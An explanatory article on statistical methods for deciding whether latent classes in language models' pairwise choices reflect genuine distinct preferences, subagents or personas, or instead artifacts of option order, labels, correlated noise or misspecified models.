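# Invariance tests and counterbalanced designs for deciding whether latent classes in AI choices are subagents

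## Latent classes in AI choice data and the claim that they are subagents

Latent class analysis is a family of statistical methods for finding hidden groups in a set of answers. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld introduced it in 1950, and psychologists use it to sort people who fill in questionnaires. Researchers have begun to apply it to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They ask a language model to choose between two options, repeat this for many pairs, and fit a statistical model to its choices. Sometimes a single ranking of the options fits these choices badly, and two or three rankings, each covering a share of the answers, fit them much better. This could be because the language model contains several subagents, or switches between several personas, each with its own ranking. But the order of the options, their labels or the wording of the question can split the answers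 in the same way, and so can a statistical model that leaves something out.

### Collecting choices and turning them into utilities

Choice data record which option an AI system picked. They mostly come from *forced choice*, in which the prompt offers two options and allows no other answer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed each language model two descriptions of the world, marked A and B, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. The 500 descriptions included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". These make 124,750 possible pairs, so an algorithm selected the ones likely to be most informative. A language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so the team presented each selected pair repeatedly, in both orders, and used the share of picks to estimate the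 probability that the model chooses one option over the other.

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then drawing one. With an open model, a researcher can read those probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated choices. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, did this for 20 language models choosing between gambles, taking the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" and rescaling them to sum to one. This removes sampling error, but the probabilities still depend on the wording and layout of the prompt.

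How to interpret such an answer is less settled. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats a one-token answer as a revealed preference, the economists' term for a preference shown by what someone does. Mazeika and colleagues classify their own questions as stated preferences, which seems the safer label because a language model's reply of "A" has no consequences for anyone.

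To get from choice probabilities to a ranking, researchers give each option a number, its utility, so that options with higher numbers win more often. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the utility of option i. Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every utility does not change the probabilities. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928 and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Mazeika and colleagues used a similar model, Thurstone's, which uses a normal distribution where Bradley–Terry uses a logistic one. In practice the two usually give very similar results.

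Whether θ can be interpreted as utility, a measure of what the chooser wants, depends on the question the researcher asked, not on the formula. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had language models pick which of two campaign advertisements was more negative about the opponent. Applied to those choices, the same formula gives each advertisement a negativity score.

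The formula also requires the odds to multiply along a chain. If a language model picks A over B at 3 to 1 and B over C at 2 to 1, it must pick A over C at 6 to 1. This rules out cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Real choice data do contain cycles. Song and colleagues found 330 among 6,000 triples of options, using gambles that psychologists had designed to provoke cycles in people. Mazeika and colleagues put the rate below 1% for the largest language models they tested. A single-preference model explains all the choices by one set of utilities plus noise and, where needed, terms for artifacts, so a researcher who uses one has to treat genuine cycles as noise.

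### Mixtures of rankings

A mixture model offers another explanation. It has several latent classes, each with its own set of utilities, and each observation comes from one of them:

P(i over j) = Σₖ wₖ / (1 + exp(−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)))

The weight wₖ is the *class share*, the proportion of observations that belong to class k. The utilities θᵢₖ, or the choice probabilities that follow from them, make up the *class profile*. The *unit of observation* is whatever the researcher assigns to a class, such as a single answer, a conversation, a prompt version or a whole AI model. In work on human rankings the unit is normally a person, but with a language model there is no equally obvious choice. *Modeling Preferences* (Pearce and Erosheva, 2023) describes the standard assumption for human rankings, which is that each judge holds exactly one of K "preference ideologies".

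Nobody observes which class a unit belongs to, so the fitted model gives only the probability that it belongs to each class, called its *class membership*. Suppose there are two classes of equal share. The first picks A over B 90% of the time and C over D 80% of the time, while the second does so 20% and 30% of the time. If the language model picks A and then C in a conversation, the probability of those choices is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under the first class and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 under the second. The conversation therefore belongs to the first class with probability 0.72/(0.72 + 0.06), or about 92%.

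That calculation multiplied the two answers' probabilities, which is legitimate only if the answers are independent within a class. In other words, once the class is known, one answer carries no further information about another. For a whole set of answers the assumption reads:

P(answers) = Σₖ wₖ × Πⱼ P(answer j | class k)

Latent class analysis assumes that the classes account for all the association between answers. When something else also links the answers, adding classes that correspond to nothing real can improve the model's fit, as Lee, Jung and Park (2020) warn in *Detecting Conditional Dependence Using Flexible Bayesian Latent Class Analysis*. The assumption fails even in ordinary survey data. They fitted two classes to 4,963 Americans' answers about the reasons for discrimination they had experienced, and found correlations within the classes from −0.28 to 0.42. A language model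 given two paraphrases of one question in the same conversation will very likely give linked answers, whatever its class.

### Three consistent orderings that look like one inconsistent chooser

The standard example of what a mixture can explain comes from voting theory, where the Marquis de Condorcet described it in 1785. It uses three orderings of the options A, B and C, each with a share of one third.

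| Ordering | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | A | B | A |
| B > C > A | B | B | C |
| C > A > B | A | C | C |
| All three pooled | A wins 2/3 | B wins 2/3 | C wins 2/3 |

Each ordering is consistent, yet the pooled answers favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. A single Bradley–Terry model fits these answers poorly. Each option wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so the best-fitting utilities are all equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair, which implies indifference even though all three orderings are firm. A mixture with three classes reproduces the table exactly.

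There is a limit to what mixtures can explain. If A beats B in a share P(A over B) of the orderings and B beats C in a share P(B over C), then at least P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1 of the orderings must contain both, and all of those place A above C. So for any three options

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The voting example is exactly at the limit, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If each option had won three quarters of the time, the sum would be 1.25, and no mixture of consistent orderings could produce those choices, however many classes the mixture had. Song and colleagues checked their 20 language models against this condition. Most met it in nearly all of the 30 combinations of gamble set and question format, but Gemma 3 27B met it in only five or six.

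Meeting the condition is weak evidence for several orderings, though. Coin flips meet it (1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2). When Song and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that flattens a language model's output probabilities, the average number of combinations that met the condition rose from 25.2 to 28.1, which they attributed to the answers drifting towards coin flips. A single noisy preference also meets it. A chooser that follows the Bradley–Terry formula behaves as if it drew a slightly perturbed set of utilities for every question and ranked the options by them, which is already a mixture of orderings. Finding a few classes with clearly different profiles would be more interesting.

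### Why the subagent reading attracts people

In Condorcet's example the orderings belong to voters, and it is easy to imagine voters inside the language model too. The idea is appealing because it turns one irrational chooser into several rational ones. It also fits how language models are trained, since they learn from the writing of millions of people who disagree. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports several orderings in open-weight language models and calls this picture a "parliament of thoughts".

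Theory lends the idea some support. The essay *Why Not Subagents?* restates an earlier argument that a system with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked, can be viewed as a committee of utility-maximizing subagents if nobody can exploit it. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) model the subagents in a neural network as probability distributions over outcomes. One way to combine these distributions is a weighted average, which has the same formula as the class mixture. They compare it to a random dictatorship, in which one randomly drawn member decides alone. They prove that under averaging a group can never make one member better off without making another worse off, so they build their theory on a rule that multiplies the distributions instead. The mixture that researchers fit to choice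 data is therefore not the rule Lee, Kondor and Ngo favour for parts that act together.

Showing that a system can be viewed as a committee also does not show that it is one. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* fits the same mixture of orderings to the choices of individual people, each of whom made 15 choices for every pair of five items. There, the mixture represents a person whose preferences are consistent at any moment but shift from one moment to the next. A single agent whose state changes can therefore explain the mixture.

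### Four claims of rising strength

A *prompt version* is one combination of wording, option order, labels and format used to ask a given question. An *artifact* is a pattern in the answers caused by how the researcher asked the question rather than by its content. A *subagent* is a part of a system that has its own preferences and helps produce the system's choices. A *persona* is a character that a language model adopts, with fairly stable traits and preferences. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that language models learn to simulate many such characters and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Unlike a subagent, a persona is a role that the whole system can adopt in one conversation and drop in the next.

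Someone who finds latent classes in choice data may then be making any of these claims:

1. The class model fits better: several sets of utilities predict the choices better than one set does.
2. The classes are not artifacts: they would turn up whichever prompt version the researcher used.
3. The classes are distinct preferences about content: they favour different options because of what the options are.
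4. The classes are subagents or personas.

A better fit is easy to get. Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology*, note that there is "no one true model" and that the number of classes is partly a matter of judgement. Even an artifact can produce an excellent fit. For example, a language model might always pick whichever option comes first. If the researcher lists each pair in alphabetical order in half the conversations and in reverse order in the other half, a latent class model with the conversation as the unit of observation will find two classes of equal share, one with the ordering A > B > C and the other with C > B > A. Both classes will be perfectly consistent, even though the language model has no preference among the options.

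Classes that persist across every prompt version may still not be distinct preferences. Two classes may have the same ranking of the options, but choices in one may follow it less reliably, so that its utilities are closer together. The classes may also reflect different factual beliefs. If the options are medicines, choices in both classes could favour the patient's recovery but reflect different beliefs about which drug works.

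Finally, stable differences over content are still differences in output. Song and colleagues say explicitly that their tests concern the structure of a language model's answers and leave the internal mechanism open. Preferences that belong to a subagent or persona should also show up outside the questionnaire, but fitted utilities do not always predict behavior there. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 sets of utilities predicted held-out choices with better than 85% accuracy. The researchers then told language models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won a competition. They compared the work the models produced for outcomes high and low in their rankings, and found that the preferences did not carry over into incentives.

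If the classes are artifacts, the questionnaire needs to be improved. In that case, a developer who retrains a language model to change its fitted utilities, as Mazeika and colleagues did to bring them closer to the values of a citizen assembly, could be correcting values that only the prompt produced. If the classes are distinct preferences, an evaluator should report each one with its share, because a user receives a single answer, not the average. If they are subagents or personas, a developer also has to find out what elicits each one and whether training one changes the others.

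## Choosing the unit of observation and the rival explanations

Before collecting answers, a researcher has to decide which units the latent classes will group. Ten thousand answers could be treated as ten thousand separate units, a thousand conversations of ten questions each, eight prompt versions, or the output of one AI model. This matters because a mixture that is obvious with one unit can be invisible with another.

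Suppose a language model follows A > B > C in half of its answers and the reverse, C > B > A, in the other half. Every option then wins half of its comparisons, just as it would if the language model had no preference and picked at random. Asking more often does not help. Let d be the gap in utility between two options in the first class, and write σ(d) for the Bradley–Terry probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). In the second class the gap is −d, and

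½ σ(d) + ½ σ(−d) = ½

whatever the value of d, so even very strong preferences cancel out.

Two answers from the same unit can tell the cases apart. If the unit is a conversation, and the language model keeps to one ordering throughout it, the answers to "A or B?" and "B or C?" go together:

| Winners of the two questions | Two opposite orderings | Indifference |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1/2 | 1/4 |
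| A, then C | 0 | 1/4 |
| B, then B | 0 | 1/4 |
| B, then C | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Both answers always fit one of the two orderings under the mixture, but only half the time under indifference. Real classes would be noisier. If each answer follows its class's ordering 80% of the time, both answers fit one of the orderings in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of conversations, and about 60 conversations are enough to distinguish this rate from 50% (with 80% power at the 5% significance level). If each answer follows the ordering only 60% of the time, the rate drops to 52%, and the researcher needs nearly 5,000 conversations.

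Unequal shares cause a subtler problem. If the first ordering has share w and its reverse has share 1 − w, the first option of a pair wins with probability

w σ(d) + (1 − w) σ(−d) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1) σ(d).

If a language model has a single ordering but guesses in a proportion α of its answers, its win probability is α/2 + (1 − α) σ(d). This is the same expression as before, with α = 2(1 − w). A language model that follows an ordering in 80% of its answers and the exact reverse in 20% therefore has the same win rates as one that always has the same ordering but guesses 40% of the time, and single answers can't distinguish the two, however many are collected.

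Chawla and colleagues, who reported several orderings in open-weight language models, treated each answer as the unit of observation. Their model draws a new class for every comparison, so it uses only the number of times each option beat each other option. With 50 options there are 1,225 pairs, and the pattern of win rates across them can rule out a single Bradley–Terry ranking, as it does in Condorcet's example. But these counts cannot show that a class lasts from one answer to the next, and lasting is presumably part of what people mean by a subagent.

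### What the answers in a unit share

A call is a single request to a language model. Two fresh calls with the same prompt share only that prompt and the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training). If the reply is a single letter, the model gives each possible letter a fixed probability, and each call draws independently from those probabilities. If A has a probability of 70% and B has 30%, a thousand calls produce about 700 As and 300 Bs, with no hidden difference between the calls that gave A and those that gave B. So if a class lasts across separate calls, something in the prompt must produce it.

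Some chat products store memories between conversations. A provider may also replace the language model during data collection, so two "classes" may be two versions of the product. Recording the version and date of each call, and asking the questions in random order over the whole period, guards against this second problem.

| Unit | What its answers share | What two classes would mean | Main difficulty |
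|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Only what all the data share | The ordering changes from answer to answer | Opposite orderings look like guessing |
| Conversation | The text so far | Each conversation settles on one ordering | Earlier answers influence later ones |
| Prompt version | Wording, option order, labels and format | Different versions elicit different orderings | Artifacts cause the same split |
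| Whole AI model | Weights | AI models differ from one another | It reveals nothing about parts of one model |

When prompt versions are the units, a large number of calls can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ten thousand calls under each of eight versions measure those versions very precisely, but there are still only eight units. Two classes of four versions each may reflect only the two orders in which the options were presented. Invariance tests can check whether such classes follow the content of the options.

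Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so a latent class could also be located in that reasoning. The reasoning might start from the patient's point of view in one call and from the hospital's budget in another, and the answer would follow from that starting point. Such a class lasts as long as the reasoning stays in the model's input. A study with only one question per call cannot detect this persistence, because each call produces new reasoning.

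### Several questions in one conversation

Asking many questions in one conversation is an easy way to collect linked answers, but the language model's earlier answers stay in its context and can influence its later choices.

Li, Li and Wan (2025), in *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models*, give an idea of how large such influence can be. They asked language models to rate their agreement with social statements from 1 to 5, then told them how many of five peers had agreed with their previous stance. Gemma 3 27B's average for individualism was 4.06 before this feedback and 2.98 after it was told that nobody agreed. InternLM 2.5 20B's average for fatalism rose from 3.08 to 3.91 when four peers agreed. Five of the nine models shifted significantly on all four attitudes in the questionnaire. Explicit feedback probably influences a model more than the mere presence of an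 earlier answer, so an ordinary questionnaire should produce smaller effects. Still, shifts of this size could easily hide a modest difference between classes.

Influence from earlier answers can look exactly like a hidden class. In probability theory, Pólya's urn shows how. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and after each draw someone returns the ball and adds another of the same colour. Urns that start out identical can end up mostly red or mostly blue. The colour sequences have the same probabilities as if each urn had a fixed, hidden proportion of red from the beginning. A language model that picks its first answer at random and then tends to stay consistent with it would behave in much the same way, and no analysis of its answers alone would distinguish it from a model with a hidden class.

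When replies are single letters, two conversations with the same questions differ only in the letters the language model has already given, so class membership could consist only in those letters. The researcher can also run an experiment that has no equivalent with human subjects, by writing the first answer into the transcript and measuring its effect on the second. If an answer of "A over B" makes "B over C" more likely whichever letters label the options, the content of the earlier answer is affecting the choice. If it only makes the model more likely to repeat the same letter, the association is an artifact. Even an effect of content would mean that the first answer helped to create the ordering, not that it revealed an existing one.

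A simpler check compares the win rate for a question in fresh calls with its win rate when it comes fifth or tenth in a conversation. A difference shows that earlier text influences the choice, but equal rates do not rule this out. In a Pólya's urn that starts with equal numbers of red and black balls, each draw changes the odds of the next, yet the average chance of red is one half at every draw.

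A researcher can get several answers from one unit without letting them influence each other by asking each question in a separate call that begins with the same opening. The opening can be a system prompt or a passage of the language model's own reasoning. The answers that share an opening form one unit, so a few hundred openings give a few hundred units. The openings are part of the prompt and can create artifacts, but these are easier to deal with than influence between answers because the researcher controls the prompt. A sensible plan might use this design for the main data and add some ordinary conversations to find out whether the classes also appear there.

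### Rivals with a single set of preferences

Before collecting data, the researcher also needs to decide what else could explain the answers, because testing each rival explanation requires particular data. For example, a term for position is useless if the researcher has shown every pair in only one order.

Random guessing is the simplest rival. Chawla and colleagues include a guessing rate in their models because language models often refuse to choose between two options, particularly in ethical dilemmas, and may state that they are picking at random. A good rival would let this rate be higher for pairs that are hard to compare. It could also include simple artifact terms, such as a bonus for the option that comes first or, in conversations, for the letter that the language model has just used.

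Correlated noise is harder to exclude. The standard models of choice add random noise to each utility and assume that the noise on one option is independent of the noise on another. That is implausible when the options resemble each other. Take a week in Rome with breakfast, the same week without breakfast, and a week in Oslo. Anything that makes Rome more attractive at some moment does so for both Rome trips, so their noise nearly cancels and breakfast decides. In Thurstone's model with correlated noise,

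P(i over j) = Φ((θᵢ − θⱼ) / sᵢⱼ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and sᵢⱼ is the standard deviation of the difference in noise between the two options. Let Rome with breakfast have a utility of 0.2 and the other two trips a utility of 0, with s = 0.1 between the Rome trips and s = 1 between either of them and Oslo. Then Rome with breakfast beats Rome without it 98% of the time, Rome without breakfast ties with Oslo, and Rome with breakfast beats Oslo only 58% of the time. With independent noise of equal size, that last figure would have to be 98%.

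A mixture can produce nearly the same figures, however. If every answer ranks Rome with breakfast above Rome without, but half rank both Rome trips above Oslo and half rank Oslo first, the three figures are 100%, 50% and 50%. A researcher would be tempted to report a Rome subagent and an Oslo subagent. Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single set of utilities with independent noise could explain their win rates and rejected that model in nearly all cases, but the same test would also reject it for the trip choices. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish correlated noise from several classes unless the model explicitly includes the correlations.

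They also say that comparing options on several attributes may produce cycles. Consider a chooser who takes the cheaper product when prices differ by at least $3 and the better product otherwise. Given a poor product at $10, a decent one at $12 and a good one at $14, the chooser picks the decent one over the poor one and the good one over the decent one, but the poor one over the good one. If the chooser follows this rule two thirds of the time and makes the opposite choice the rest of the time, the win rates match those in Condorcet's example, even though they come from a single decision rule with no competing orderings. Researchers can fit this rival explanation if they record the attributes of every option in advance.

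Finally, the units may differ continuously instead of falling into groups. In a set of gambles, for instance, some openings might make a language model slightly more willing to take risks and others much more so, with every degree in between. A model for this is

P(i over j in unit u) = σ((θᵢ − θⱼ) + zᵤ(λᵢ − λⱼ)),

where zᵤ is the unit's position on the scale and λᵢ measures how much option i gains as z rises. Latent classes are the special case in which z takes only a few values. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) quote a defence of a popular method for grouping people by their development over time, which concedes that distinct groups are unlikely to be strictly real and intends them as "an approximation of an underlying continuous process".

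The two-answer test does not rule out this rival explanation. If the average utilities are equal, λ falls from A to B to C, and z varies widely around zero, then units with positive z mostly follow A > B > C and units with negative z mostly follow the reverse. The linked answers show that the units differ, but not that there are two kinds of unit. Testing whether the values of z cluster requires many answers from each unit, because two or three leave each value too uncertain to reveal a gap between clusters.

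### How often false classes appear

Psychologists have studied false classes for more than two decades, mostly in growth mixture models, which sort people by how a measurement changes over time. In 2003 Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran showed that several classes can look optimal even when the data come from a single group. The usual model assumes that measurements within a class follow a normal distribution. If the real distribution is skewed, two normal curves fit it better than one because the second fits the long tail.

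Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020), in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, measured how often this happens. They simulated five measurements per person for one group, with 500 samples at each combination of sample size and skew, and fitted models with one and two classes. They then compared the models in several ways, including the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters, and a bootstrap test, which compares the gain in fit with gains in data simulated from the one-class model. These are the percentages of samples in which each method wrongly favoured two classes under the usual normal model:

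| Sample size | Normal data | Slight skew | More skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | BIC 9%, bootstrap 3% | BIC 9%, bootstrap 2% | BIC 15%, bootstrap 4% |
| 800 | BIC 3%, bootstrap 3% | BIC 15%, bootstrap 14% | BIC 41%, bootstrap 41% |
| 3,200 | BIC 0%, bootstrap 3% | BIC 86%, bootstrap 94% | BIC 100%, bootstrap 100% |

With skewed data, larger samples made the bootstrap test worse, because they gave it more power to detect that one normal curve was wrong, and the only alternative was a second class. This is a problem for research on language models, where another 10,000 answers may cost a few dollars. Enough data will favour extra classes if the single-preference model is even slightly wrong. But when Guerra-Peña and colleagues improved the one-class model by using a family of curves that allows for skew and heavy tails, BIC never chose the false second class at any sample size.

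Answers of A or B cannot be skewed in that sense, so these percentages do not transfer directly to choice data. The closest parallel comes from educational testing. The Rasch model gives the probability of a correct answer as σ(ability − difficulty), which is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to a person and a test question. It assumes that all questions separate strong from weak students equally sharply. In *Spurious Latent Classes in the Mixture Rasch Model*, Alexeev, Templin and Cohen simulated a single group of students taking a test whose questions differed in sharpness, and fitting the results with a mixture of Rasch models required more than one class. The same error can occur in choice data if some comparisons are noisier than others. *The Impact of Multidimensionality on Extraction of Latent Classes* reports that when tests measured two abilities at once, mixtures of Rasch models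 tended to produce more classes than there were abilities, especially when the structure of the test was complex. A language model that weighs two attributes of each option may well produce extra classes in the same way.

Bengt Muthén, a statistician who co-developed the Mplus software that many of these studies use, discussed the warning on the Mplus forum in 2009, in *Normality assumption in mixed models*. He agreed that a better BIC does not make classes meaningful, but called the warning "overstated" because it may lead researchers to stay with a one-class model that distorts their results. Data can be skewed because there really are two groups. He suggests using theory and variables from outside the model to judge whether classes are meaningful. In one of his examples, students in a class with failing mathematics scores later dropped out of high school much more often than the others,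 which is hard to explain if the class only fits the tail of a skewed distribution.

Muthén is right that fit cannot settle whether classes are real, because a flexible one-class model can absorb real classes and a rigid model can create false ones. Neither side would accept classes based on BIC alone, so they agree more than the word "overstated" suggests. With language models, the evidence beyond fit might be behavior in a different task or a change in the classes when the researcher changes the prompt.

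### Comparing the gain in fit with simulated data

The practical test is to ask how much a class model would improve the fit if there were only one set of preferences.

1. Fit the rivals and keep the single-preference model that predicts held-out answers best.
2. Fit the class model to the same answers and compute the gain G = 2(L_class − L_single), where L is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data.
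3. Simulate several hundred data sets from the fitted single-preference model. Use the same pairs, the same prompt versions, the same number of units and the same number of answers per unit as in the real study.
4. Fit both models to each simulated data set and compute G again.
5. Find the proportion of simulated gains that are at least as large as the real one. With R simulations, the usual p-value is (1 + the number of such gains) / (1 + R).

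If none of 499 simulated gains reaches the real gain, the p-value is 1/500, or 0.002. Simulation is necessary because the standard chi-squared tables only apply if every parameter has a true value, and when there is only one class, the share and utilities of a second class have none.

For a fair comparison, the class model should include the same guessing and artifact terms as the single-preference model. Otherwise, the difference in fit combines the improvement from extra classes with the loss from the missing terms. Fitting a mixture also involves a search that can stop at a poor solution, so researchers start it many times from random values and keep the best result. If the real data get 1,000 starts and each simulated data set gets ten, the simulated gains will be too small and the real gain will look too large by comparison.

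Most importantly, the test is only as good as the single-preference model in step 1. The bootstrap test in the table above, which uses this same procedure, found false classes in 3% of samples when the one-class model was right, but in all large samples when the model ignored the skew. For the trips to Rome and Oslo, simulating from a model with independent noise would make two classes look necessary, while simulating from one with correlated noise would probably show that a single chooser produces just as large a gain. It is therefore worth running the test against each serious rival, not only the one that predicts best, and against a combination of them if the data allow it.

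The simulation is still needed when researchers justify extra classes by predicting held-out answers, as many do. Held-out prediction protects against fitting random noise but not against a wrong single-preference model, because a mixture that fits correlated noise in one part of the data will also fit it in the held-out part.

If some rival reproduces the gain, the answers give no reason to prefer classes to that rival. Classes may still exist, as the study may have been too small to detect them. To check, the researcher can simulate data from the fitted class model and count how often the test detects the classes. If it detects them in only 30% of the simulated studies, a negative result is only weak evidence against classes. It is also worth running the simulation before collecting data, with invented but plausible utilities, to find out how many units and how many answers per unit the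 study needs.

### Deciding how many classes to allow

The number of questions per unit limits how many classes the data can support. With n two-answer questions, there are 2ⁿ possible answer patterns, so 2ⁿ − 1 proportions can vary freely. A model with K classes and a separate choice probability for every question in every class has nK + K − 1 parameters. For two classes, two questions give 3 proportions, which are too few to estimate the 5 parameters. Three questions give 7 proportions for 7 parameters, which leaves none for checking the model. Four questions give 15 proportions for 9 parameters, which leaves 6. So although two answers per conversation can reveal an association, a study of latent classes needs at least four, and preferably more. Replacing the free probabilities with utilities reduces the number of parameters, but then the classes depend on the Bradley–Terry formula being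 right.

Song and Hong (2026), in *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas*, calculated how many classes their data could support before choosing their models. They analyzed a million AI-written profiles of fictional Koreans, noting whether each profile mentioned five activities such as watching videos or reading online. Five yes-or-no features allow 31 free proportions. Six classes would have needed 35 parameters, which is too many, and five would have used 29, which is nearly all of them, so they mainly compared models with one to four classes. Because almost any extra class is statistically significant in a million records, they also decided in advance that a new class had to show a new combination of activities, not just more or fewer mentions overall. They settled on four classes and described them as patterns in the profiles, not as groups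 of consumers.

Their rule adapts well to choice data, where a new class should have a different ranking of the options, not just weaker or stronger utilities. Before seeing any answers, a researcher can write down such a rule, the maximum number of classes to consider and the smallest share that counts as a class. The search should always include a one-class model. If the best number of classes is the maximum, the researcher should extend the search or, if the data cannot support more classes, report that the number is unknown.

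The study by Li and colleagues shows what can go wrong when the unit is the whole AI model. Separately from the experiment with feedback, they had language models rate 640 statements and reduced the ratings from nine of the models to four scores per model, for hierarchy, egalitarianism, individualism and fatalism. They then fitted mixtures of normal distributions to these scores and got six "personas", with names such as "Disillusioned Egalitarian" and "Detached Analyst". Three personas contained one model each, and the other three contained two each.

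The search covered two to six classes and selected the number with the lowest BIC. Because one class was not a candidate, the search would have reported at least two personas even if all nine language models came from a single population. It selected six, the largest number allowed, so seven or eight classes might have had an even lower BIC.

Nine units are also far too few for such a model. In the study's specification, each class has its own mean and covariance matrix, so six classes require 89 parameters, but nine language models with four scores each provide only 36 numbers. If a class has only one member, its mean can match that member exactly while its spread shrinks towards zero. Unless the software prevents this, the likelihood rises without limit and BIC's penalty cannot offset it.

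The published scores suggest a simpler description without personas, in which the nine language models form one group and differ by degree on a single scale. Across the models, the correlation is 0.89 between egalitarianism and fatalism scores and −0.91 between individualism and fatalism scores. Nine points are not many, but they lie roughly along a line, as a single scale would produce, with InternLM 2.5 20B at one end and Gemini 2.0 Flash near the other.

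## Balancing the order and labels of the options

Suppose a language model has no preference between two options, i and j, but reacts to their order. Under one wording of the question it picks the first option 90% of the time, and under another it picks the second option 90% of the time. If the researcher always lists i first, the language model picks i 90% of the time under the first wording and 10% under the second. A mixture model that treats each prompt version as one unit of observation will then produce two classes with opposite preferences. If the researcher lists i first in half of the calls under each wording, the language model picks i 50% of the time under both, and the apparent difference in preference disappears.

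The remedy in this example is counterbalancing, which means showing every option equally often in every position and under every label. The researcher should also use the balanced data to measure the effects of position and label, because averaging over positions and labels can hide more of these effects than it removes.

### Estimating the position effect

A simple model of the position effect adds a constant β to the Bradley–Terry formula. It is easiest to write in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing i:

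i listed first: log-odds = θᵢ − θⱼ + β

i listed second: log-odds = θᵢ − θⱼ − β

A positive β favours the first option and a negative β favours the second. Averaging the two log-odds cancels β and leaves the gap in utility, while half of their difference is β.

Suppose i is chosen 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.85, so β is about 1.52 and the gap in utility is about 0.67. Without the position effect, i would be chosen about 66% of the time. The average of 90% and 30% is 60%, which understates the preference.

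*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the options always appear in the same order, we can estimate only the sum of the preference and the position effect. If option i is always listed first and wins 90% of the time, the cause could be a preference alone, a position effect alone, or any combination of the two that adds up to 2.20 in log-odds.

However, *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that β can still be estimated when each pair appears in only one order, as long as the pairs form a suitable closed loop. Suppose the researcher lists A before B, B before C, and A before C, and the first option wins 73% of the time in each pair, which is a log-odds of 1. Without a position effect, the steps from A to B and from B to C should add up to a log-odds of 2 for A over C, or 88%. The observed log-odds is only 1. A β of 1 accounts for the shortfall, which leaves the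 three options with equal estimated utility.

This only works if the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly. A mixture of several orderings can produce the same three win rates with no position effect. A study of latent classes tests whether such a mixture exists, so it should not assume there is none in order to estimate β. Showing each pair in both orders avoids the problem.

Balancing the order of the options can't reveal ties, which are calls where the language model has no preference. Zhang and colleagues also prove that forced choices are compatible with any proportion of ties. If the model chooses i 60% of the time, it might prefer i in 60% of calls and j in 40%. Or it might prefer i in 30% and j in 20%, and have no preference in the remaining half, which it splits in the same 60:40 ratio. Distinguishing these cases requires a question that allows "no preference" as an answer.

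Replies that are neither A nor B raise a similar problem. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts each one as half a vote for each option, whereas Chawla and colleagues discard them. Half votes make a refusal look like indifference, while discarding refusals can make a pair's win rate depend on a few calls. It is safer to record these replies as a third outcome, along with the order and labels used in each call.

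### Separating labels from positions

In most forced-choice prompts, option A is also the first option, so a tendency to pick A could be due to the letter or the position. *PageRecall* (2026), for example, describes a system that answers four-option questions about research papers. On 50 questions, it chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D, which was always last, 22 times. The developers then asked each question three times with the answer texts in different slots and took a majority vote. This spreads the advantage of the last slot over different answers, but D is still last in every version, so this method does not show whether the letter or the position causes the effect.

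Researchers disagree about whether an option's position or its label affects choices more. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), language models choosing from lists of up to 160 options favoured the early ones even when the researchers reversed the numbering, which suggests that position matters more. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews evidence that labels matter more, including a tendency to pick "A" across 43 models that persisted when the options were in random order. The answer probably depends on the model and the length of the list, so a study needs data that can separate the two effects.

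Crossing two orders with two label assignments gives four cells for each pair. Let the gap in utility be 0.5, the position effect 0.8 in favour of the first option, and the label effect 0.4 in favour of A. Then i wins this often:

| | i has label A | i has label B |
|---|---|---|
| i listed first | 85% | 71% |
| i listed second | 52% | 33% |

Comparing the rows gives the position effect, and comparing the columns gives the label effect. The usual swap, with A always at the top, covers only the top left and bottom right cells. Averaging their log-odds still gives the correct gap of 0.5, but the position and label effects are combined into a single effect of 1.2. The swap is therefore enough for ranking options, but not enough to explain why two prompt versions with different labels produced different classes.

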